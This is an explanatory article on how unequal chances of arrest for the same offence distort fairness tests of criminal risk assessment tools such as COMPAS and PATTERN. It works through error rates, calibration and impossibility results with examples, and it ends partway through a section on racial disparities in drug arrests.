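# Unequal chances of arrest for the same offence, and what they do to fairness tests of criminal risk assessment tools

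## What do risk assessment tools predict, and how are they judged fair?

In criminal justice, a risk assessment tool is a scoring rule or statistical model that estimates how likely police are to arrest a person again. Courts, parole boards, prisons and probation services use the estimates to help decide whom to release, on what conditions and under how much supervision. The data behind these tools record rearrest, so they leave out new offences for which police make no arrest. People still usually say the tools predict reoffence, meaning that the person commits a new offence.

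If offenders in one group are more likely to be arrested than offenders in another, a tool can pass a fairness test that uses arrests but fail the same test using offences, or the reverse. Most research on this problem comes from the United States and compares Black and White people, so its figures may not hold for other countries or groups.

### The tools and their uses

Until the mid-twentieth century, American judges and officials assessed risk using their own judgement alone. In 1961 the Vera Institute, a New York non-profit, began the first pretrial screening programme, which considered a defendant's community ties, job, education and prior record. In *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*, Blomberg, Bales and colleagues (2010) describe the tools that followed, first point scales with weights that professionals agreed on, and then tools with statistically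 derived weights. Supporters argue that such tools predict better than professional judgement alone and leave less room for personal bias.

The US Bureau of Justice Assistance, in *Risk Assessment Landscape*, sorts current uses of risk assessment tools by six decision points: pretrial, jail, prison, release, parole and probation. Before trial, officials use a score to help decide whether to release or detain a defendant. In prison or on probation, they mostly use it to help choose programmes and the level of supervision.

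The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, from about 750,000 cases. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) reports that courts in 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts had adopted it by December 2025. The tool gives each defendant separate scores from 1 to 6 for missing court and for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. In the two districts with usable data, 92% of released defendants in the lowest category had no recorded new criminal activity before their cases closed, compared with about 60% in the highest.

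The First Step Act of 2018 requires federal prisons to assess every prisoner's risk, and they use a tool called PATTERN to do it. Staff add up points for factors such as age, criminal history, misconduct in prison and completed programmes, and the total places the prisoner in one of four risk categories. Eligible prisoners in the two lower categories can earn five extra days of credit towards early release for every 30 days of programme participation, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). GAO, Congress's audit office, reports in *Federal Prisons* (2026) that about 45% of people who leave federal prison have a new arrest or return to custody within three years.

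COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe, is at the centre of the fairness debate. It draws about a third of its information from official records, a third from a questionnaire and a third from a scripted interview. It produces scores from 1 to 10, which Northpointe labels low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) and high (8 to 10).

### From an offence to a record

An offence becomes a record in steps, and some offences drop out at each step. First, someone has to notice the offence. A burglary victim may call the police, but a drug sale has no victim to report it, so it usually comes to light through proactive enforcement, meaning police patrols, stops and searches that find offences. Officers then decide whether to write a report and how hard to investigate. If they identify a suspect, they may make an arrest or issue only a warning or a citation. A prosecutor decides whether to file a charge,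 and which one. The defendant is convicted only if they plead guilty or a court finds them guilty, often many months later.

Many crimes are never solved. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared, or solved, 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Those percentages cover only crimes that police knew about, so the share of all crimes that police solve is lower.

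They are also rates per offence, and someone who commits several offences can be arrested for any of them. If each offence carried an independent 20% chance of arrest, someone who committed five would have about a 67% chance of being arrested at least once. Tests of a tool depend on the *arrest probability*, the chance that someone who reoffends during the follow-up period is rearrested at least once. Someone who reoffends but is not rearrested is a *hidden reoffender* and is counted in the data as a non-reoffender. Police also sometimes arrest people who have committed no offence, who are then wrongly counted as reoffenders.

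Developers use rearrest because no complete record of reoffending exists. Arrest is usually the first point at which an official record links a named person to an offence, so it misses fewer offenders than charge or conviction, and arrest records already exist. Using conviction instead removes some mistaken or weak arrests, but convictions take longer to observe and also reflect the decisions of prosecutors and courts. Conviction data can also be hard to obtain. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) reports that outside experts and advocates urged the Justice Department in 2022 to consider defining recidivism by conviction. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced a project to build such a measure, but eleven months later the National Institute of Justice still did not know when the data would be ready.

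The exact outcome also varies between tools. For PATTERN, it is any rearrest or return to federal custody within three years, including arrests for drunk driving but no other traffic offences. The New Mexico researchers counted any new arrest or criminal charge while a case was pending. In a 2009 study of COMPAS, Northpointe required a charge and a court filing as well as an arrest serious enough for fingerprinting. Where charges count, prosecutors help determine who is counted, and Severson and colleagues note that charging practice differs considerably between jurisdictions.

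### Four measures of fairness

To test a tool, researchers take people it scored in the past, look up who was arrested again within a fixed period, and compare the results by group. The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the methods paper for the American news organisation's 2016 investigation. They cover defendants in Broward County, Florida, who received COMPAS scores before trial in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica counted both medium and high scores as "high risk".

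| | Black, not rearrested | Black, rearrested | White, not rearrested | White, rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated low risk | 990 | 532 | 1,139 | 461 |
| Rated high risk | 805 | 1,369 | 349 | 505 |
| Total | 1,795 | 1,901 | 1,488 | 966 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome, here rearrest within two years. It is 51% for Black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39% for White defendants (966 of 2,454).

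The *positive predictive value* is the share of people rated high risk who go on to have the outcome. It is 63% for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% for White defendants (505 of 854).

The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome who were rated high risk. For COMPAS, it was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for White defendants (349 of 1,488). The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the outcome who were rated low risk, which was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for White defendants. A tool has *error-rate balance* if both rates are equal between groups, and COMPAS is far from that on these figures.

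*Calibration* means that people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whichever group they belong to. It resembles equal predictive value but applies to each score separately, and a tool can be close to calibrated while its predictive values differ. In one later reanalysis of the Broward data, among defendants who scored above the low category, 46% of Black defendants and 32% of White defendants had high scores, and the rest had medium scores. This difference raises the predictive value for Black defendants even when the outcome rate in each category is nearly the same for both groups.

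A judge who reads a score wants calibration, because without it a 7 would mean a different level of risk for a Black defendant than for a White one. A defendant who will stay out of trouble has more reason to care about the false positive rate, which is the chance that such a person gets a high rating.

Risk assessment tools are not always calibrated across racial and ethnic groups. At the same PATTERN score, Black, Hispanic and Asian people released from federal prison have a lower chance of recidivism than White people, which the National Institute of Justice describes as overprediction of their risk. Some agencies cannot test calibration across these groups because they lack the data. In the New Mexico study, race and ethnicity were missing for 64.6% of the sample.

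### The COMPAS dispute

Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) argued in *Machine Bias* that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. At the time, Broward County used the scores to help set bond, and judges in nine states received the results of such assessments at sentencing. The article's evidence was COMPAS's error rates. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have a high rating. Among those who were arrested again, White defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low rating.

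Differences in age, sex, prior record and seriousness of the charge account for part of the gap. Chouldechova found that among people with no new arrest, the odds of a high rating were about 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. Adjusting for those differences lowered the ratio to 1.72.

Northpointe rejected the charge in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that the reporters had chosen statistics that ignored the groups' different base rates, and that the scales were equally accurate for both. In September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, who were outside the company, published their own reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They applied the standards that psychologists use to check educational tests for bias, which amount to a check of calibration. Among people with low scores, 29% of White and 35% of Black defendants had a new arrest.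 At medium scores the figures were 53% and 56%, and at high scores 73% and 75%. Once the score was known, adding race did not improve the prediction by a statistically significant amount.

The rates matched less closely for violent offences. Police rearrested 38% of White and 47% of Black defendants with high scores on the violence scale, though race was again not statistically significant after adjusting for the score. In both comparisons, Black defendants had the higher rearrest rate at every risk level. Judged by arrests alone, COMPAS if anything slightly understated the risk of Black defendants, whereas readers of *Machine Bias* might have expected the opposite.

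The error-rate gap remained in the critics' own analysis. Flores and colleagues recalculated the false positive rates as 42% for Black defendants and 22% for White defendants. Counting only the top category as high risk lowered the rates to 14% and 5%, a wider gap in relative terms. Both sides used much the same counts but divided them differently.

Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe had designed the recidivism scale for people under supervision after conviction, so pretrial defendants were the wrong group to test it on. Broward County was nevertheless using it on them. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later reported an important error in the files ProPublica had built to study two-year recidivism. The base rates of 51% and 39% are better read as the figures the parties argued over than as firm estimates for Broward County.

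### Why the measures conflict

Within a year, mathematicians and computer scientists had shown that no redesign of COMPAS could have satisfied everyone. Chouldechova set out the reason in one identity, where p is the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The formula for the false positive rate follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1−FNR) of them. If a share PPV of all flags is correct, there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying this ratio by the number of correct flags gives the number of false positives, and dividing that number by the (1−p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

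Suppose a tool has a predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the base rate of rearrest is 50%. The tool flags 300 of the 500 people whom police later rearrest. Because its predictive value is 60%, it also wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people who are not rearrested, so the false positive rate is 40%. In the second group, the base rate is 40%. The tool flags 240 of the 400 people who are rearrested and wrongly flags 160 of the other 600, so the false positive rate is 27%.

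Lowering the first group's false positive rate to match the second's would raise its false negative rate. To reach 27% with the same predictive value, the tool could make only 133 wrong flags in the first group and therefore only 200 correct ones. It would then miss 300 of the 500 people whom police later rearrest, raising the false negative rate from 40% to 60%. For the real Broward figures, Chouldechova calculated that matching the false positive rates in this way would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to around 70%.

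The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if every flag is correct, since both false positive rates are then zero, but no real tool comes near that. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores with many levels. They required calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both for people who do not. A tool can meet all three conditions only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and it can come close to meeting them only if it is close to one of those two cases. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including scoring by a human official.

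The choice of fairness measure therefore affects who bears the errors. Chouldechova considered a simple rule that gives people with a high rating the maximum penalty and people with a low rating the minimum. Among people who are not rearrested, the groups' average penalties then differ by the gap between the maximum and minimum multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, if the maximum were 12 months longer than the minimum, Black defendants with no new arrest would serve on average about two and a half months more than White defendants with none. Chouldechova suggested that it may be better, at least in some cases, to let predictive values differ, for instance by setting a separate threshold for each group. Kleinberg and colleagues made no recommendation.

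### The outcome that both sides took as given

All these calculations start by separating people with a new arrest from people without one. ProPublica's reporters wrote of a defendant with no new charges that she "did not reoffend". Flores and colleagues concluded that differences in average scores pointed to "true differences in the likelihood of recidivism", although they listed the reliance on new arrests among their study's limitations. Both sides needed arrests to be an equally good guide to reoffending in each group, ProPublica to show that the tool was wrong about Black defendants and Flores and colleagues to show that it was right.

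Chouldechova noted at the end of the 2017 paper that the outcome of interest is reoffence, "which is not what we observe", and that fairness tests may mislead if the groups differ in how often offenders are caught. This problem is usually called *label bias*, meaning a systematic error in the recorded outcome, and here the error differs between groups. The impossibility results still hold mathematically, but the p in the identity is the base rate of rearrest. If offenders in two groups have different chances of arrest, the groups could have equal base rates of reoffence but different base rates of rearrest, or the reverse.

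Hidden reoffenders are also counted in the wrong cells of the table. Those with high ratings are among the 805 or the 349 "false positives", although the tool predicted their behaviour correctly. The 990 and the 1,139 apparent successes include hidden reoffenders with low ratings, whose reoffending the tool failed to predict.

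## What happens to each fairness criterion when one group is likelier to be arrested?

Under two simplifying assumptions, measuring reoffending by arrests gives the correct false negative rate. It makes predictive value and the outcome rate at each score too low, by a factor that differs between groups. It makes the false positive rate too high, by an amount that depends on both how much reoffending there is and how much of it leads to arrest.

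### Notation and assumptions

Let q be a group's base rate of reoffence and d its arrest probability, the chance that a reoffender is rearrested at least once. A *true* rate is calculated from reoffence, and a *measured* rate is the same rate calculated from rearrest. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with the outcome who had a high rating, so it equals one minus the false negative rate.

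The first assumption is that police rearrest only people who have reoffended. The second is that, among a group's reoffenders, the chance of arrest doesn't depend on the score. Police may catch half the reoffenders in one group and a quarter in another, but within each group they catch the same share of low scorers as of high scorers. A group's rearrest rate is then dq.

Machine learning researchers call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled data. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed. A patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may still have it. Most methods in the field rely on the second assumption, known as "selected completely at random". They usually apply it to a whole data set, whereas here it has to hold only within each group. *When are time-to-event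 models a waste of time?* (2026) describes the assumption as both the most widely used of its kind and the most restrictive.

*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020), which studies the problem for risk assessment tools, describes both assumptions as unrealistic for arrests. The assumptions are still a good starting point because they keep the algebra short and make it easy to see what changes when either one fails.

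### An even-handed tool, tested on arrests

In a hypothetical example, two groups each contain 1,000 people, of whom 400 reoffend. In both groups, the tool gives a high rating to 280 of the 400 reoffenders and to 120 of the 600 others. Measured against actual reoffending, its false negative rate is 30%, its false positive rate is 20% and its predictive value is 70% (280 of the 400 people rated high reoffend). The groups differ only in the probability that a reoffender is arrested, which is 50% in group A and 25% in group B.

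| | No reoffence | Reoffence, no arrest | Reoffence and arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, rated high risk | 120 | 140 | 140 |
| Group A, rated low risk | 480 | 60 | 60 |
| Group B, rated high risk | 120 | 210 | 70 |
| Group B, rated low risk | 480 | 90 | 30 |

An analyst who has only arrest records cannot tell the first two columns apart and adds them together. The fairness test then gives these results:

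| | True value, both groups | Measured value | Group A, measured | Group B, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | q = 40% | dq | 20% | 10% |
| Predictive value | 70% | d × PPV | 35% | 17.5% |
| False negative rate | 30% | unchanged | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 20% | [(1−q)FPR + q(1−d)TPR] / (1−dq) | 32.5% | 36.7% |

On these figures the tool looks biased against group B. A high rating in group B is half as likely to be followed by an arrest, and people in group B with no new arrest are somewhat more likely to have had a high rating. Both differences come entirely from the groups' unequal chances of arrest for the same offence.

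### Predictive value and calibration

Among people rated high-risk, police rearrest a share d of those who reoffend and none of those who do not, so the measured predictive value is d times the true one.

The same reasoning applies at every separate score. The rearrest rate at a score is the reoffence rate at that score multiplied by d. An analyst who knew d could therefore recover the reoffence rate by dividing:

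reoffence rate at a score = rearrest rate at that score / d

If d is the same in both groups, calibration to rearrest and calibration to reoffence are equivalent. If d differs, a tool can have either but not both, except at scores where nobody reoffends.

If Black reoffenders are likelier to be arrested than White ones, dividing rearrest rates by d widens the gap that the National Institute of Justice found between Black and White people with the same PATTERN score. PATTERN then overpredicts reoffending for Black people by more than it appears to from arrest records. For COMPAS, rearrest rates at each risk level were slightly higher for Black defendants, so under the same assumption the reoffence rates could be equal for both groups or higher for White defendants.

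*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) states that COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of rearrest and biased as a measure of reoffence. The claim about reoffence holds only if the groups' chances of arrest for the same offence differ, which calibration figures cannot establish. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite studies of racial disparities in arrest. They also argue from a lack of evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, but this is weak support for equal offending rates.

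### Error rates

The measured false negative rate is correct because, under the second assumption, people with a new arrest are a representative sample of the reoffenders in their group. The share of them with low ratings therefore matches the share among all reoffenders. In the example, this share is 60 of 200 in group A and 30 of 100 in group B, both 30%.

The measured false positive rate, by contrast, does depend on the chance of arrest. Its denominator is everyone without a new arrest, a share 1−dq of the group that includes the hidden reoffenders. Among them, people who did not reoffend but whom the tool wrongly flagged make up a share (1−q)FPR of the group, and hidden reoffenders whom the tool correctly flagged make up a share q(1−d)TPR. Adding these two shares and dividing by 1−dq gives the formula in the table.

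The formula is easier to interpret with one more symbol. Let h be the share of hidden reoffenders among people without a new arrest, which is q(1−d)/(1−dq). Then:

measured FPR = FPR + h × (TPR − FPR)

In group A, 200 of the 800 people without a new arrest are hidden reoffenders, so h is 25%. In group B, 300 of the 900 are, so h is 33%. Any tool that predicts better than chance has a higher TPR than FPR, so hidden reoffenders make its FPR look higher than it is. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017) proved the equivalent relation for any data set with unrecorded positive cases in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, and showed how to correct the error if h is known.

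Equal arrest probabilities do not guarantee a fair comparison of false positive rates, because h depends on the reoffending rate q as well as the arrest probability d. Suppose police catch half of all reoffenders in both groups, but 40% of one group reoffend and only 20% of the other. With the same tool as before, the measured false positive rates are 32.5% and 25.6%, although the true rate is 20% in both. The error can also be larger for the group with the higher arrest probability. If 60% of group A and 30% of group B reoffended, with arrest probabilities of 50% and 25%, the measured rates would be 41% and 32%.

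Hidden reoffenders also lower the AUC, a common measure of accuracy. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means the scores are no better than chance. By Jain and colleagues' formula, the measured AUC is (1−h) times the true AUC plus h/2. In the example, the true AUC is 0.75 in both groups, and the measured values are 0.69 and 0.67. Fogliato and colleagues report that COMPAS has a measured AUC of about 0.69 for both Black and White defendants. Northpointe's argument that COMPAS is equally accurate for both groups therefore applies to reoffending only if h is similar in both.

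### Recalibrating the tool to rearrest

So far the tool has been fixed and only the test has changed. In practice, developers also fit the scores to arrest data, so errors in the arrest records affect the ratings as well as the test.

Suppose a developer relabels the example tool so that each score gives the chance of rearrest. Checked against arrests, a score of 20% is now accurate in both groups. But it means a 40% chance of reoffending in group A (20% divided by 50%) and an 80% chance in group B (20% divided by 25%). A judge who treats two defendants with this score alike is holding the one from group A to a much stricter standard.

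Dividing every score in a group by the same constant leaves their order unchanged, so the tool still ranks people correctly within each group. Across groups, the order can reverse. If half of reoffenders in group A are arrested, someone there with a 15% chance of rearrest has a 30% chance of reoffending. If only a quarter are arrested in group B, someone there with a 10% chance of rearrest has a 40% chance of reoffending. This can happen even when the tool predicts arrests accurately. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) notes that a model that predicts a recorded outcome well may still predict the true one badly if the errors in the record are not random.

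The original high and low ratings correspond to rearrest rates of 35% and 10% in group A, and 17.5% and 5% in group B. If a court treats anyone with at least a 20% chance of rearrest as high risk, it flags the same 400 people in group A as before and nobody in group B. Measured against actual reoffending, the false positive rate becomes 20% in group A and zero in group B, and the false negative rate becomes 30% in group A and 100% in group B. The tool remains perfectly calibrated to rearrest in both groups.

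This is why the result about the false negative rate applies only if the arrest data did not shape the tool. In experiments reported in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), researchers changed a growing share of one group's positive labels to negative before training a model. True positive rates shifted considerably, most of all in that group. Having too few members of the group in the training data harmed fairness much less.

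### An impossibility result about the wrong base rates

When tested against reoffending, the example tool in its original form satisfies everything that the two sides in the COMPAS dispute asked for. Its predictive values, false positive rates and false negative rates are all equal between the groups, which is possible because the groups reoffend at the same rate. An analyst with arrest data would see rearrest rates of 20% and 10% and conclude from Chouldechova's identity that no useful tool could meet all three criteria. That conclusion is correct for rearrest but false for reoffence, since the example tool meets all three.

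Trying to satisfy the criteria on arrests can then do harm. For predictive value, the measured figure in group B cannot exceed 25%, even if everyone rated high-risk reoffends. In group A it is already 20% if the tool flags people at random. Unless the tool does worse than chance in group A, the two measured values can match only between 20% and 25%. The true predictive value is then 40% to 50% in group A and 80% to 100% in group B, so equality on arrests would require the tool to flag people in group A on far weaker grounds.

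Equalising the measured error rates does less harm, but it still puts group A at a disadvantage. One way is to raise group A's measured false positive rate from 32.5% to 36.7% without changing the false negative rates. The tool would have to flag about 33 more people in group A who do not reoffend, which raises the group's true false positive rate to 25.6%. The alternative is to make the tool more accurate for group B, which would lower that group's true rate to 13.75%. Either way, the false positive rates measured from arrests match, but group A has the higher true rate.

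Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, proved more generally that if the errors in the records differ between groups, equalising a tool's error rates on those records leaves its true error rates unequal, unless the tool is no better than chance. They assume that a rating depends on the true outcome only through the recorded one, which differs from the assumption here, so their formulas give different amounts.

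They also experimented on a standard machine-learning data set, reversing 30% of the labels for women and leaving the men's labels unchanged. They then trained one model normally and another that was required to have equal true positive rates for women and men. The requirement raised the false positive rate for men from 47% to 84% and lowered accuracy for men from 80% to 73%.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that if COMPAS is biased as a measure of reoffence, a fairness constraint corrects the bias and should not reduce accuracy about reoffence. This is plausible for some tools. For example, the recalibrated tool with its 20% cut-off flags nobody in group B, so a requirement of equal error rates would push it to flag people there, and 70% of those with the original high rating do reoffend. But applied to the original, even-handed tool, the same requirement adds 33 wrong flags. Whether a constraint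 helps depends on the tool and on the size of the label bias, neither of which can be determined from the constraint itself.

### The example applied to COMPAS

The impossibility results are often taken to mean that the COMPAS error-rate gap exists only because base rates are unequal. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with a hypothetical case in which every Black reoffender in Broward County is rearrested and enough White reoffenders escape arrest to make the two groups' reoffence rates equal.

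Applying the formulas above to ProPublica's counts gives a version of the same case. If the arrest probability for White defendants is 77%, their measured base rate of 39% corresponds to a reoffence rate of 51%, the same as for Black defendants. About 296 White defendants are then hidden reoffenders. If 52% of them had high ratings, like the White defendants with a new arrest, the true false positive rate for White defendants is 16%, down from the measured 23%. The rate for Black defendants stays at 45%. The predictive value for White defendants rises from the measured 59% to a true value of 77%, while the value for Black defendants stays at 63%.

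With equal base rates, COMPAS would look less fair to Black defendants on both error rates and predictive value. Fogliato and colleagues varied the share of high ratings among reoffenders who were not rearrested, rather than assuming that their scores matched those of rearrested ones. For most values, the disparities were still larger than the measured ones. These results all assume that White reoffenders are less likely to be arrested, and the scenario is not evidence that 77% is the right figure.

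Arrest records alone cannot supply the figure, because they give only the product dq, and many pairs of values have the same product. A 20% rearrest rate could mean that 40% reoffend and police catch half of them, or that 25% reoffend and police catch four in five. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) makes the same point more generally. When a label is missing, the outcome may be rare or may often go unrecorded, and the data cannot show which.

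The two assumptions set a minimum for d, the probability that a person who reoffends is arrested. No score can have a rearrest rate above d, since that would require more than 100% of the people with that score to reoffend. Flores and colleagues found that 73% of White defendants with high scores had a new arrest. If the assumptions hold, d is at least 73% for White defendants, and no more than about 54% of all White defendants reoffended.

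An analyst has to assume more to get an estimate instead of a minimum. Fogliato and colleagues tried two methods on the COMPAS data, each with four kinds of model. In the first, they assumed that some defendants are certain to reoffend, so that d equals the highest predicted chance of rearrest. This gave arrest probabilities of 82% to 88% for White defendants and 88% to 93% for Black defendants. In the second, they assumed that every defendant is either certain to reoffend or certain not to, which gave 45% to 46% for White defendants and 56% to 58% for Black defendants.

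Both methods put the figure for White defendants lower with most models, but Fogliato and colleagues attribute the difference to false assumptions and weak models. Across different splits of the data, the first method's estimates for White defendants had a standard deviation of 8 to 11 percentage points. The two methods' estimates for White defendants are about 40 points apart, so neither method is a sound basis for correcting a fairness test.

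### If police make false arrests

The first assumption fails whenever police rearrest someone who has not reoffended. Let f be the chance that a non-reoffender is rearrested, and suppose it is unrelated to the score. The rearrest rate at each score is then d times the share who reoffend plus f times the share who do not. To recover the reoffence rate, an analyst has to subtract f from the rearrest rate and divide the result by d − f. The closer f is to d, the weaker an arrest is as evidence that someone has reoffended.

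False arrests mainly distort the false negative rate, which was correct until now. Suppose police wrongly rearrest 5% of the non-reoffenders in group A. That is 30 people, 24 of whom have low ratings because the tool rates most non-reoffenders low. The records now show 230 people with a new arrest, 84 of them with low ratings, so the measured false negative rate rises from 30% to 36.5%. The tool seems to miss more reoffenders in group A than in group B, but the 24 additional "misses" are people whom it rated correctly and police should not have arrested.

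The other measures change less. The measured predictive value in group A rises from 35% to 36.5%, because six of the wrongly arrested people had high ratings, which now count as correct predictions. The measured false positive rate rises from 32.5% to 33%.

Jain and colleagues' theorem also covers this case. An analyst can use it to recover both true error rates from the measured ones, but needs to know two shares for each group. The first is h, the share of people without a new arrest who reoffended, and the second is the share of people with a new arrest who reoffended. Using conviction instead of arrest should raise the second share, but it also misses more reoffenders and so raises h.

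If police arrest a reoffender for an offence that someone else committed, the mistaken arrest causes no error in these calculations, because the record still correctly shows that the person reoffended.

### If high scorers are likelier to be arrested

The second assumption is harder to defend. People with high scores usually have longer criminal records, so police may already know them. They may also commit more offences, which gives them more chances to be caught. Bekker and Davis describe a similar pattern in medicine, where a disease with few symptoms is harder to diagnose, so the patients whose disease goes unrecorded are the ones who most resemble healthy people.

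Suppose that in group A police arrest 168 of the 280 reoffenders with high ratings (60%) and 31 of the 120 with low ratings (26%). The group's overall arrest probability is still about 50%. The true false negative rate is 30%, but the measured rate is 16%, since only 31 of the 199 people arrested had low ratings. The measured rate is lower because police also missed most of the reoffenders whom the tool missed. If arrest remained unrelated to the score in group B, its measured rate would still be 30%, and the tool would seem to miss reoffenders there almost twice as often as in group A.

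Because of this pattern, dividing rearrest rates by the average arrest probability also overstates the risk of people with high ratings and understates the risk of people with low ones, though it still ranks them in the right order. In group A, the measured predictive value of a high rating is now 42%, and the rearrest rate among people with low ratings is about 5%. Dividing both by the average arrest probability of 50% gives estimated reoffence rates of 84% and 10%, but the true rates are 70% and 20%.

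The measured false negative rate could also be too high. If experienced offenders had high scores and were good at avoiding arrest, hidden reoffenders would tend to have high ratings. Fogliato and colleagues show that the measured rate is too high exactly when the odds of a high rating are greater among hidden reoffenders than among rearrested ones. They consider that unlikely in practice, so the measured rate is more likely to be too low. They also derive bounds that need no assumption about how arrest relates to the score.

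### Arrest per offence and arrest per person

All the formulas use each person's probability of arrest over the whole follow-up period, but much of the evidence on policing concerns the chance of arrest for a single offence, which criminologists sometimes write as Q. *Linking the Crime and Arrest Processes* (Blumstein, Cohen and colleagues, 2010) treats Q as varying between individuals. Nguyen and Reuter use the chance of arrest conditional on use to study whether possessing marijuana has become riskier in the United States. Such figures depend heavily on whether the unit is one occasion or one user over a year.

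If each offence carries an independent chance a of arrest, someone who commits n offences escapes every time with probability (1−a)^n. The arrest probability is therefore:

d = 1 − (1−a)^n

Suppose the chance of arrest per offence is 1% in one group and 3% in the other. The table shows the probability of arrest for different numbers of offences, and the results a fairness test would give for the example tool. The tool's true predictive value is 70% and its true false positive rate is 20% in both groups.

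| Offences per reoffender | Arrest probability (1% / 3% per offence) | Measured predictive value | Measured false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% / 3% | 0.7% / 2.1% | 39.9% / 39.6% |
| 10 | 10% / 26% | 6.7% / 18.4% | 38.8% / 36.5% |
| 100 | 63% / 95% | 44.4% / 66.7% | 29.8% / 21.5% |

If one group is three times as likely to be arrested for each offence, its members are still nearly three times as likely to have been arrested at least once after ten offences, but only one and a half times as likely after a hundred. The gap narrows because police eventually catch most people who offend very often, in either group. Using the threefold difference in the formulas without adjusting for the number of offences would therefore exaggerate the error in predictive value and calibration for frequent offenders.

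The table shows the opposite pattern for false positive rates. When reoffenders commit only one offence, nearly all of them in both groups avoid arrest, and both measured rates are far too high, by almost the same amount. After a hundred offences, 37% of reoffenders in the first group have still not been arrested, compared with only 5% in the second, and the measured rates are eight percentage points apart. More frequent offending can therefore make one fairness measure more accurate while widening the measured gap between the groups on another.

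The length of the follow-up period has a similar effect, because a longer period leaves time for more offences. If people in both groups offended once a month, their arrest probabilities would be 6% and 17% over six months, and 30% and 67% over three years. A pretrial study that follows people until their cases close and a three-year study of released prisoners could therefore find different amounts of bias in the same tool, even if policing did not change.

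Arrest probabilities can also differ between groups when police treat every offence alike. Suppose each offence carries a 3% chance of arrest, and reoffenders commit 10 offences each in the first group and 20 each in the second. Their chances of being arrested at least once are then 26% and 46%. The same formulas apply as when police are biased, and rearrest again overstates how many people reoffend in the second group relative to the first. Some would not call that unfair, since the second group's reoffenders commit twice as many offences each. A tool that claims to predict whether someone will reoffend still gets that wrong, but a court that cares about the number of offences might prefer its scores.

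How often people reoffend can break the second assumption too. If reoffenders with low scores commit 10 offences each and those with high scores commit 30, a 3% chance of arrest per offence gives them a 26% and 60% chance, respectively, of being arrested at least once. These are the same probabilities that cut group A's measured false negative rate from 30% to 16%, but here they arise without police paying extra attention to people with high scores.

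## How unequal is the chance of arrest for the same drug offence?

Drug offences provide some of the clearest evidence that offenders in different groups face different chances of arrest. Because no victim reports these offences, the chance of arrest depends heavily on where officers patrol and whom they search.

Most drug offences never reach a police record. Beckett (2004), in *Race and Drug Law Enforcement in Seattle*, estimated that drug users in the city obtained heroin, cocaine or methamphetamine about 46,000 times a month at the start of the 2000s. Seattle police made about 100 arrests a month for supplying serious drugs, or roughly one for every 460 transactions. If every sale carried that chance of arrest, independently of the others, someone who made 100 sales would have about a 20% chance of being arrested at least once.

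Police arrest Black Americans for drug offences at several times the rate of White Americans, and researchers disagree about why. Black users may use drugs more often, buy them in more public places, or use drugs that police pursue harder. Police may concentrate on some areas because of violent crime there, or they may single out Black suspects. Any of these could raise Black drug offenders' chance of arrest, and each would distort a fairness test based on arrests in the same way. But if Black respondents hide their drug use from interviewers more often than White respondents do, survey-based estimates overstate the gap in the chance of arrest.

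### Setting survey answers against arrests

Each year the US government asks a large sample of people aged 12 and over about their drug use, in the National Survey on Drug Use and Health. Researchers use the answers to estimate the chance of arrest in two ways. Some divide police figures by the amount of offending respondents report. Others calculate the share of respondents admitting an offence in the past year who were arrested. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) took the second approach in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, as a step towards rescoring real tools. They found that among men who reported drug offences or drunk driving, Black and Hispanic men were more likely than White men to have been arrested.

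National figures in Mitchell and Caudy (2013), in *Examining Racial Disparities in Drug Arrests*, are enough for a simple estimate of the first kind:

1. In 2009, 10.9% of Black people and 8.9% of White people reported using an illicit drug in the past month. Drug use was therefore 1.22 times as common among Black people.
2. The drug arrest rate for Black people was about 3.6 times the rate for White people.
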